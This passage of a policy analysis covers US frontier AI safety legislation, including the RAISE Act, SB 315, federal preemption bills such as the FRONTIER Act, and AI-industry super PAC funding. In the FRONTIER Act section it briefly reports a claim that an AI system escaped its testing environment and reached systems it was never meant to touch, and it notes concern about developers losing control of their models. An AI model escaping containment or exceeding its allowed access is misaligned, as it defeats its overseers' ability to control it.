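The amendments also added a requirement for a public report on each new model. Large developers must now register their owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

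The industry had time to make its case before Hochul acted on New York's bill. CCIA published a comparison of the two states' approaches in October 2025, after California had enacted its law. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked California to avoid inconsistent rules, and New York's amendments gave it much of that consistency. The similarity between the laws doesn't show that CCIA or OpenAI asked for any particular change. Hochul could have chosen California's text as a model without prompting if she wanted to sign a safety law with less opposition.

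OpenAI listed the amended RAISE Act among the state laws it supported by June 2026. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helps fund, nevertheless campaigned against Bores for writing it.

### Illinois brought the audits back

Illinois's SB 315 is a different test of developers' positions because it requires more of them than California's SB 53. OpenAI backed SB 315 in its policy agenda of 3 June 2026, more than a month before Governor Pritzker signed the bill into law. It had not done the same for SB 53.

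The audits make that support more significant. In California, Wiener had proposed annual independent audits of each large developer from 2030, but he dropped this under industry pressure. Illinois's audits begin in January 2028, two years earlier than California's would have.

OpenAI endorsed SB 315, so by June 2026 it no longer opposed all state involvement in frontier safety. It still wanted Congress to override the state laws eventually, and if that happened before 2028, Illinois's audits might never begin.

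## Did the push for federal preemption offer rules in place of state laws?

The 2025 attempts at preemption offered no binding duties for frontier developers. From June 2026, members of Congress drafted bills that did, and some of those duties were stricter than the state ones. The public would lose little if stricter federal audits replaced those required by Illinois's SB 315, but losing the audits without a replacement would undo much of what supporters of the state laws had won since 2024.

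| Attempt | State laws at risk | Federal duties offered |
|---|---|---|
| Company submissions to the White House, March 2025 | Laws on frontier models | None that bind |
| Budget bill, May to July 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Defence bill, November to December 2025 | AI laws in general | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws the administration considers "onerous" | None |
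| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that conflict with a national standard | A "minimally burdensome" standard, for Congress to write |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier safety laws, with no end date | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports, emergency orders |
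| Senate talks, September 2026 | AI laws, with the scope unpublished | A duty of care and a power to block models |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | A revised FRONTIER Act |

### What the companies asked for in March 2025

The companies made the first requests for preemption, when the White House invited advice on its AI strategy. OpenAI offered a voluntary partnership in return for protection from state frontier rules, and Google asked for preemption without listing any duties. No state had a frontier safety law at the time, so both companies were seeking protection from future laws. Those terms might have prevented SB 53 from taking effect.

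Google wanted "a risk-based approach to AI applications based on existing regulations" instead of new laws, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Google treated frontier models separately, but a company that found existing law sufficient for applications probably did not want heavy duties on models.

Microsoft's priorities were different. According to Axios, which saw a summary of Microsoft's submission, the company asked for investment in infrastructure, job training, access to data and protection against AI fraud. Microsoft also backed NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the government's AI testers. Axios did not list preemption among the requests.

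Anthropic asked the government to test powerful models and, according to Fortune (2025), also wanted 50 gigawatts of extra electricity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wanted faster permits for transmission lines, Fortune found, but they agreed less about regulation.

OpenAI also urged the administration to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American AI companies. It objected mainly to European copyright law. Five months later, it proposed Europe's code of practice as a substitute for California's rules.

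### The ten-year moratorium

On 8 May 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft vice chair Brad Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. They and two other technology executives pressed for minimal regulation and maximum government support, according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025). Two years earlier, Altman had asked Congress to regulate AI.

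Days after the hearing, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill that Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". With some exceptions, it would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models or automated decisions. No frontier safety law was in force yet, so the moratorium would first have blocked laws on subjects such as deepfakes and hiring. Until 2035, it would also have stopped California, New York and Illinois from enforcing the frontier safety laws they later passed. The bill set no federal duties for developers in place of the state laws.

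Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal broadband money, so a state that enforced its AI laws could have lost funding for rural internet connections. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported a dispute over whether the condition applied to only $500 million of broadband funding or to much more. One critic said the condition would hold the money "hostage".

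The Texas Tribune names four of Cruz's fellow Republicans, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, among the moratorium's most ardent opponents. Blackburn wrote to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, to object. Senators then voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium from the bill, according to the Center for American Progress. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, since even Cruz voted to remove the provision after his compromise with Blackburn collapsed.

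Anthropic opposed the 2025 efforts at preemption. Amodei argued that states should keep the authority to set transparency and safety standards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), a company-by-company comparison. OpenAI's position on this ban is less clear. Its March letter asked for light regulation and for narrower protection than a ten-year ban on state laws, so the letter does not establish that OpenAI supported the ban.

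In September 2025, Senator Cruz published a national AI framework and introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 entries, including Meta, Microsoft, a16z, NetChoice and TechNet. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI are not on it, although Google helps fund NetChoice.

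Cruz was trying to loosen federal rules as well as block state ones, so the list of his supporters is better evidence of a wish for less regulation than of a wish for national regulation. A company can, however, endorse a package without liking every part of it.

### The defence bill

The moratorium's supporters tried again in November 2025 with the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. According to the Center for American Progress, reports emerged on 17 November that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the bill. Trump backed the idea the next day, demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes".

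Quinlan (2025) reported that week, in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, that Republicans were still promoting language that would block states from enforcing AI laws. They had no federal safety standard ready to replace those laws. A defence bill near the end of the year was also a poor place to write one, because members would have had a few weeks to settle questions that California had argued over for two years.

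Thune was doubtful. He told Fox News that the moratorium was "controversial, as you know" and that the White House was looking for a version that "preserves states' rights". Cruz told Fox News that the White House was "driving" the talks. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill in December.

Leading the Future, funded partly by OpenAI's president, was campaigning for a national approach around this time, but OpenAI itself had not publicly asked for this provision. Anthropic's opposition to preemption earlier that year is clearer evidence of what a company wanted.

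### The executive order

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast reports. Senators had voted 99 to 1 to remove such a condition from the budget bill less than six months earlier.

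An executive order can't repeal a state law. Government lawyers have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said days after Trump signed the order that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

Suppose the task force had sued California over SB 53. Congress had passed no frontier safety law, so the government could not have argued that SB 53 conflicted with federal safety duties. It would have needed a less direct argument, such as that the law burdened interstate commerce or compelled speech. If it had won, developers would have had no legal duty to publish a safety framework in California, and the executive order would not have created one.

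The first big fight was over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, a different kind of law that dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based on notices, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

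xAI took a more definite position by suing than a company does by asking for a national framework, because a court that strikes down a state law doesn't replace it with a federal rule. But the law xAI challenged concerned discrimination, not catastrophic risk, so the lawsuit doesn't contradict Musk's support two years earlier for SB 1047, a frontier safety law.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". A policy statement mostly explains how an agency interprets the law, and judges don't have to agree with it.

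Trump's order did little to discourage states. Six months after he signed it, they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 a few weeks later.

### The White House asks Congress for a standard

On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The same day, EPIC called the plan "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". But the plan did ask for legislation, which could create duties that the December order couldn't. In early June, Trump signed a second order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

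Any bill also needed votes from both parties. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, written for the technology policy group TechFreedom, Jung (2026) argued that preemption would require bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved. The earlier attempts support this argument, since Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress throughout 2025 and still failed twice to pass preemption.

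Sen. Marsha Blackburn was one Republican who wanted federal rules in exchange for preemption. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, her proposal would place a duty of care on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The proposal's full title also refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". She therefore probably resisted the 2025 moratorium because it would have preempted state laws without setting federal rules, rather than because she opposed any national standard.

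### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to sign a preemption bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He found Lori Trahan, and on 4 June 2026 the two released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. They praised the states' "serious work" in an accompanying Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, but argued that protections "that depend on your zip code are not enough".

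The draft combined preemption with the main duties in the three state laws. According to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The auditors would judge whether the framework was good enough and whether the company followed it. CAISI could receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

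The draft was stricter than state law in some respects. It covered contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out of its whistleblower protection, and gave employees who suffered retaliation twice their lost pay. It would also have let state attorneys general enforce the federal duties. It was weaker in other respects. For example, it allowed 15 days for most incident reports, while New York allows 72 hours.

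The draft's preemption was much broader than the duties it imposed. It covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and it would have expired after three years. Roll Call reported that Trahan's office said it would override California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on watermarks. It would also have "federalized" the three frontier safety laws, which has the same legal effect. The draft offered federal replacements for those three laws, but not for all the other laws that counted as regulating development.

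*AI Preemption* (2026), by the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, argues that the word "development" could cover almost any rule about how AI behaves. Developers' safety frameworks treat training as the main stage for safety work, so a company could describe a rule about a model's outputs as a rule about its training.

Suppose a state law forbids chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. The state would call this a deployment rule, the kind of rule the draft expressly protected. A developer could reply that it can comply only by retraining the model. The state would have the better argument, but winning in court might take years, and by then the preemption would have nearly expired.

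On 16 June, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and an independent asked Congress to remove the preemption, as reported in Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Brad Carson of Public First Action, who is also president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake".

Trade associations were friendlier to the draft. BSA (2026), which represents software companies, called it "credible and substantive". TechNet said the draft should help advance a "long-overdue conversation" in Congress about national rules. TechNet had also backed Cruz's framework, with its waivers from federal rules, so it was willing to welcome very different proposals as long as they promised to end the patchwork of state laws.

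Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have supported the whole draft without going beyond its published position. The draft's preemption went further than OpenAI had requested in its policy agenda the day before, and the draft did not include the power Anthropic wanted to block dangerous models.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the frontier safety part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The text had changed a lot in the seven weeks since the draft. The table compares the strictest state rule on each point with the two federal proposals, using the summaries from Trahan's office.

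| Point | Strictest state rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit in Illinois, from 2028 | Licensed auditors check compliance and the framework's adequacy | Yearly compliance audit, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers |
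| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| Whistleblower protection | In California and Illinois | Employees and contractors | None |
| Government power to stop a model | None | None without a court | Emergency orders |
| Preemption | Not applicable | Laws on model development, for three years | Transparency, audits and incident reports on frontier risks, with no end date |

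The FRONTIER Act's fines would be far larger than the states'. A large developer that published its framework 60 days late could owe up to $1 million under SB 53 and up to $60 million under the FRONTIER Act.

The new thresholds would reduce requirements for some companies and increase them for others. All three states would require a developer that has trained a frontier model, has $600 million in revenue and has spent $900 million on AI development over three years to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion, and the states could no longer require one themselves. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending would have lighter duties under state law but would have to write a full framework under the federal act.

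The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, would face the closest supervision. They would have to hire a licensed body to assess their safety work continuously and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

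The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. Renewal would require the secretary to find the danger again. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. None of the three states has given its officials comparable power.

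The bill's preemption was also narrower than the June draft's. It barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in only three areas, and states could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. The word "new" makes it somewhat unclear whether the bill covered laws already in force, but the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. SB 53's whistleblower protection probably falls outside the three areas, so California might have kept it.

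Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, argued for acting quickly by saying that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems "it was never supposed to touch" (press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Her co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect".

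Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that preemption would start immediately, while the market for licensed assessors would take years to develop. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks and the licensing rules for assessors. If Congress had passed the bill at the end of 2026, Illinois's audit requirement could have been preempted a year before audits were due to start, with nobody yet licensed to carry out the new assessments. Congress could solve this by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

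The group also objected that developers would decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it. The objection is fair for most releases, because an emergency order requires an imminent risk. But state law has the same weakness, and the FRONTIER Act at least adds an outside assessor and an official who can intervene.

### Developers' positions on the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act came close to what OpenAI had requested in June. It combined binding federal duties with preemption limited to the same risks. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, another 2026 statement, OpenAI asks states to keep aligning their laws as a step towards a national standard and warns against "chaos at the state level". By September it was calling for mandatory national rules. These positions gave OpenAI good reason to support the bill, at least in principle.

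Anthropic's position is harder to reconcile with its statements. Its own draft bill, which became public three months after the FRONTIER Act, was weaker than that act on two important points. The FRONTIER Act required evaluators to hold a federal licence instead of certifying themselves, and it let the Commerce Department block a model before defending the order in court.

Anthropic's draft had one advantage over the FRONTIER Act: its court orders might last longer than the Act's emergency orders, which apply only to imminent risks and last only 90 days at a time. But Anthropic had demanded a strong federal standard, and its draft offered lawmakers less than a bipartisan bill already contained.

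Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had each shown some interest in limiting state AI laws or in Cruz's framework, but that doesn't establish whether they wanted the FRONTIER Act's audits. Meta's and Microsoft's positions on the act would be the most informative, because both companies had publicly supported a proposal with waivers instead of audits. If they also supported the FRONTIER Act, that would suggest they cared more about having uniform rules than about what the rules required.

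### The Senate talks

Cruz had changed course by September. He, Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating the Senate bill that would pair preemption with a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The duty would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and a company could challenge a block in federal court. Stan, citing a Reuters report, writes that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

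Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. The senators published no text, so it was unclear whether the bill would override only frontier safety laws or many others as well. Still, their terms differed greatly from the moratorium Cruz had promoted fifteen months earlier.

Sources told Semafor that a resignation at Anthropic largely motivated the talks, as reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Members of Congress were also worried about recent cyber incidents and about developers losing control of their models. These events probably did more to make federal duties politically possible than complaints about the patchwork of state laws, which companies had made throughout 2025 without getting a safety bill.

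Reuters' sources included a lobbyist involved in the talks, so companies or their representatives had a chance to influence the terms. The report doesn't identify the lobbyist's client. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as having models advanced enough for the bill to cover.

### A Democratic House and a federal floor

The November elections gave Democrats control of the House from January 2027. Broadband Breakfast reports a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, to include the floor Trahan proposed on 19 November.

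If federal law set only minimum requirements, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports even if the federal deadline were 15 days. Massachusetts could still require evaluations every four months even if federal law required only one audit a year. The federal duties would also apply in states with no frontier safety law. But developers would still have to check fifty states for stricter rules, a burden they had asked Congress to end.

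No preemption law had passed by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no later action. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The FTC had proposed but not adopted its policy statement, and all three state safety laws remained in place.

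### Why lobbying reports don't answer the question

Federal lobbying reports omit which side a company took, which makes reports that name the 2025 budget bill hard to interpret. The bill contained both the moratorium and a large tax break for research spending. A company would have named the bill in its report whether it lobbied for the moratorium, against it, or only for the tax break.

The FRONTIER Act has the same problem on a smaller scale. One developer might ask Trahan to delete the audits, another to delete the preemption, and a third to pass the bill unchanged, yet all three could describe their work as "H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act".

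The spending totals are even less informative. For 2024, Meta reported about $24 million in federal lobbying, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million. But Meta's total includes lobbying on privacy, children's safety and competition law, and the reports give no separate amount for AI or preemption. Companies can also choose between two legal definitions of lobbying, one of which includes some state and grassroots work, so their totals may not cover the same activities.

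Adding up the reports can count the same money twice, because a company with its own lobbyists normally includes payments to outside firms in its total, and those firms report the same payments as income. The reports also come late. Companies have until 20 January 2027 to report what they spent between October and December 2026, so lobbying on Trahan's floor proposal will become visible only after the new House has met.

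### Federal rules or no rules?

Developers' comments on the June draft would be much better evidence of what they wanted. Obernolte said he was releasing the draft to hear from stakeholders before introducing a bill. By July the sponsors had removed the three-year limit on preemption and left out the whistleblower protection, but they had also narrowed the preemption and added emergency orders. A developer that asked for the first two changes wanted more protection from state laws and fewer federal duties, while one that asked for the last two wanted roughly the exchange of state laws for federal rules that it described in public. The companies could easily publish their comments.

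Each company's response to a federal bill that imposed duties on developers without preempting state laws would also help show what it wants. A developer that wants national safety rules should prefer that bill to no federal law, even if it would rather have a single rulebook, while one that mainly wants relief from state laws would lose interest. OpenAI has partly met this test by supporting state laws until Congress acts, but it expected Congress to override them later.

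Companies' responses to Trahan's revised bill will show more directly whether they wanted federal rules. The bill would bind developers nationally and still let California, New York and Illinois go further. If a company that spent two years asking for a federal framework opposes the bill only because stronger state laws would survive, then it cared more about uniformity than oversight. If it also opposes the bill's audits, then it never wanted a substantial framework.

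## Who paid for the AI super PACs, and whose views the money expressed

Unlike a lobbying report, a donation to a super PAC usually shows which side the donor took, but it can be hard to decide whose donation it was. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) includes OpenAI among the companies and people that "collectively" gave over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. OpenAI said in June that it had given nothing to any super PAC. Whether it belongs on that list depends mostly on whether $25 million from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, counts as OpenAI's money.

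### Leading the Future

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists only four contributors for 2025, who gave a total of $50.1 million. Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million on 22 August, which the filing attributes equally to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each in September. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

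Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $12.5 million each in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. That brought each founder's total to $25 million, the same as the Brockmans' joint total. The Washington Examiner reported that the super PAC then raised nothing between April and June.

Leading the Future passes its money to party arms, which buy the ads. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that the Democratic arm had received $24.5 million from Leading the Future by mid-October, plus $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway. The Republican arm, American Mission, also got $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, according to NOTUS. A third arm, Building the Future, started running ads in October for supporters of data centres.

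Leading the Future takes its design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, with which it shares a strategist. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the model as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want unwelcome rules and rewarding friends in both parties. Separate party arms help because voters see ads from a group that supports their own party.

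Outside donors gave the network's super PACs about $76 million, including the gifts to the arms. The a16z founders supplied two-thirds of it and the Brockmans one-third. The total is much less than the $125 million that Leading the Future claims to have raised. If that figure includes a second $25 million that the Brockmans promised but never gave, about $24 million is still unexplained. That amount could be in the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors, or in other pledges.

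The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to a finding by The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That equals about four-fifths of the $37.6 million in campaign spending that Citation Needed counts. Campaign Legal Center had already complained to the FEC in May about two newly formed companies, which it called shells.

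If the complaint is right, the public can't see which consultants made the ads, what they charged or whether any also worked for a candidate. The last point matters because super PACs aren't allowed to coordinate with campaigns. But committees don't normally have to list a contractor's subcontractors, so the complaint depends on whether the companies did any real work. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

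### Public First

The Public First network also has a lead super PAC and an arm for each party. The main difference is that its super PACs get most of their money from a nonprofit, Public First Action.

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the lead super PAC had raised $4.9 million by the end of September. Six Anthropic employees gave almost two-thirds of it:

- Dario Amodei, the chief executive: $1 million
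- Peter Lofgren: $999,900
- Shauna Kravec: $500,000
- Jan Leike: $400,000
- Nicholas Joseph: $250,000
- Adam Jermyn: $5,000

Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind also gave $250,000, and Dillon Bowen of OpenAI gave $5,000.

The party arms depend much more on the nonprofit, Public First Action. It supplied $15.4 million of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy had raised, according to Transformer's tracker. It also supplied $7.9 million of the $8.4 million that Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) lists for that PAC.

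The three super PACs had raised about $29.7 million, excluding transfers between them. Public First Action gave $24.3 million of that, or 82 per cent. Anthropic's staff gave about $3.4 million, including smaller gifts to the party arms.

The public can identify nearly everyone who paid for Leading the Future's super PACs, but only a small share of those who paid for Public First's.

The two sides told CNBC they had raised more than $200 million (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). Super PAC filings account for only about $106 million of that, even though they cover three more months of fundraising. Much of the rest could be in the nonprofits, so the larger total is a poor guide to how much either side could spend on campaign ads.

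### Meta and Guardrails Alliance

Meta's $65 million is the largest contribution from any company in these networks. Around late June 2026, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a website that tracks the spending, listed Meta's California committee ($20 million) and American Tech Excellence ($45 million) as dormant. It also listed two active Meta groups, Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. Together, Meta's groups had spent only $1.9 million. A large unspent fund can still influence legislators because they know Meta could use it against them.

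Guardrails Alliance is far smaller. It had raised $741,778 by the end of June and wanted to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Seven OpenAI employees have given it more than $215,000. Gage also lists two unions among its backers, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors.

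| Network | Main named donors | Outside money in its super PACs | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | About $76 million | Think Big (Democrats), American Mission (Republicans), Building the Future (data centres) |
| Public First | Public First Action, $24.3 million; Anthropic staff, $3.4 million | About $30 million by September | Jobs and Democracy (Democrats), Defending Our Values (Republicans) |
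| Meta | Meta, $65 million | $65 million | Committees for California, Texas, Illinois and other states |
| Guardrails Alliance | OpenAI staff, over $215,000; unions | $0.7 million by June | None listed |

Andreessen and Horowitz, the Brockmans, Meta and Anthropic together gave $180 million, counting Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action. Their gifts could therefore account for Campaign Legal Center's total without any gift from OpenAI itself.

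### Four tests for whose gift it was

Four tests help to decide whether a gift belongs to a company:

1. **Whose funds paid for it?** If the company paid, the gift is the company's.
2. **Who decided to give?** A chief executive who spends private money on the company's main political cause is harder to separate from the company than an engineer who does the same.
3. **Who advised?** If the company's policy staff helped to plan the gift or set up the group that received it, the company took part even if it paid nothing.
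4. **Did the company disown it?** This counts for more if the company did it early and publicly, and explained what it disagreed with.

The first two tests should carry the most weight, because a company can disown a gift once it becomes embarrassing. The other two matter most when an executive gives private money. Theodore Schleifer, a New York Times reporter quoted in Obsolete, thinks executives give in a personal capacity so that "you can have it both ways". The company can deny the gift or take credit for it, whichever is more useful.

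Meta clearly passes all four tests, since it paid, made the decision and announced the first committee itself. Perplexity's $100,000 is also a company gift. The $50 million from a16z's founders should count as the firm's money. The first half came through its management company, the founders run the firm, and its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, took part in the early discussions about the network. The network also campaigned for a single national rulebook, which is a16z's published policy.

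An investor's gift does not necessarily express the views of the companies it has invested in. Sledge accurately writes that OpenAI's president "and its investors" funded Leading the Future, since a16z owns a stake in OpenAI. But a16z has also backed many other AI companies and has its own reasons to oppose state laws. Attributing investors' positions to the companies they fund would also wrongly imply that Anthropic opposed SB 53, because its investors Google and Amazon belong to a trade group that did.

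### The Brockmans' $25 million

Leading the Future's filing lists the Brockmans as the donors, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI repaid them. Other OpenAI executives gave very little to politics in 2025. Sam Altman's largest contributions that year were $7,000 and $6,600, both to Democrats, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. If OpenAI's leaders had agreed to fund Leading the Future privately, more of them would probably have given.

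According to Obsolete, Brockman told WIRED in February 2026 that his personal political donations served OpenAI's founding mission. That makes it harder to believe that the donations were separate from the company.

The strongest evidence against OpenAI concerns advice from Lehane, its head of global affairs, who joined Brockman and McCune in the early talks. Transformer reports that people in AI policy also believe Lehane picked Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders, and that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. Vlasto had been the main spokesman for Fairshake, which Lehane helped create.

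OpenAI's June statement says that employees may advise political organisations in a personal capacity. That is reasonable for a researcher who volunteers for a campaign, but much less convincing for Lehane, who manages OpenAI's relations with governments, when he advises on a group that campaigns about AI law.

Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, texted Transformer in May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt directly with the super PAC's two leaders. Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never funded it or its affiliates and that the two leaders make every decision themselves. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that Lehane was consulted when the group was starting but has no current role.

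Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, since the filings list no gift from the company. His remark that the funders have a say is more important, and he was in a good position to know. But it came from one person in an informal message, and it doesn't show that OpenAI ever used its influence.

### How OpenAI disowned the gift

In February 2026, the same week that Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action, Lehane sent OpenAI's staff a memo. Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that the memo ruled out gifts to PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Lehane told her that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending, but he had already helped to set up a group that OpenAI says it doesn't control.

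In its much firmer June statement, OpenAI wrote that no outside political group "speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views", and promised to be open about any change in its approach. It also criticised groups that use fake grassroots campaigns. Days later, according to Transformer, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had been running anonymous accounts on X.

OpenAI published this statement almost nine months after the Brockmans gave their money, and after Leading the Future had run ads against Bores. The statement didn't list any of the network's policies that OpenAI rejected, though Lehane told a reporter around that time that the company wasn't "so much into the tactics". The Tech Oversight Project accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role in creating the super PAC. That accusation is too strong, because the filings support OpenAI's claim that it gave no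 money, but the statement was misleading because it left out Lehane.

The delay mattered in Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist quoted by Obsolete, wrote that congressional offices routinely said "OpenAI wants" before describing what Leading the Future wanted. This is only one strategist's account, but Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI researcher, seems to have seen the same problem. He welcomed the June statement because employees could now show it to congressional staff.

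### OpenAI's staff objected

Employees had pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for staff on 1 June. Lovely based the article on internal Slack messages and credits employees with changing Brockman's mind. He is a severe critic of OpenAI, but the messages are better evidence than his opinion.

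Some employees gave money to the other side. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 each to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores, according to Fearn. People who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to the campaigns of Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a Colorado Democrat. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, describe this as a split inside the company.

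These gifts show that a number of OpenAI's own researchers thought Leading the Future was harmful enough to spend their savings opposing it. Like the Brockmans' gift, they don't show what OpenAI itself wanted. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, drew a more favourable conclusion about the company, telling Inc. that employees seemed to feel free to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

### The second $25 million

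Leading the Future said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told The New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March. The money did not arrive then or in the next three months, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

Ten days after OpenAI's June statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". He said he felt terrible that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company". The Times published the message at the end of September.

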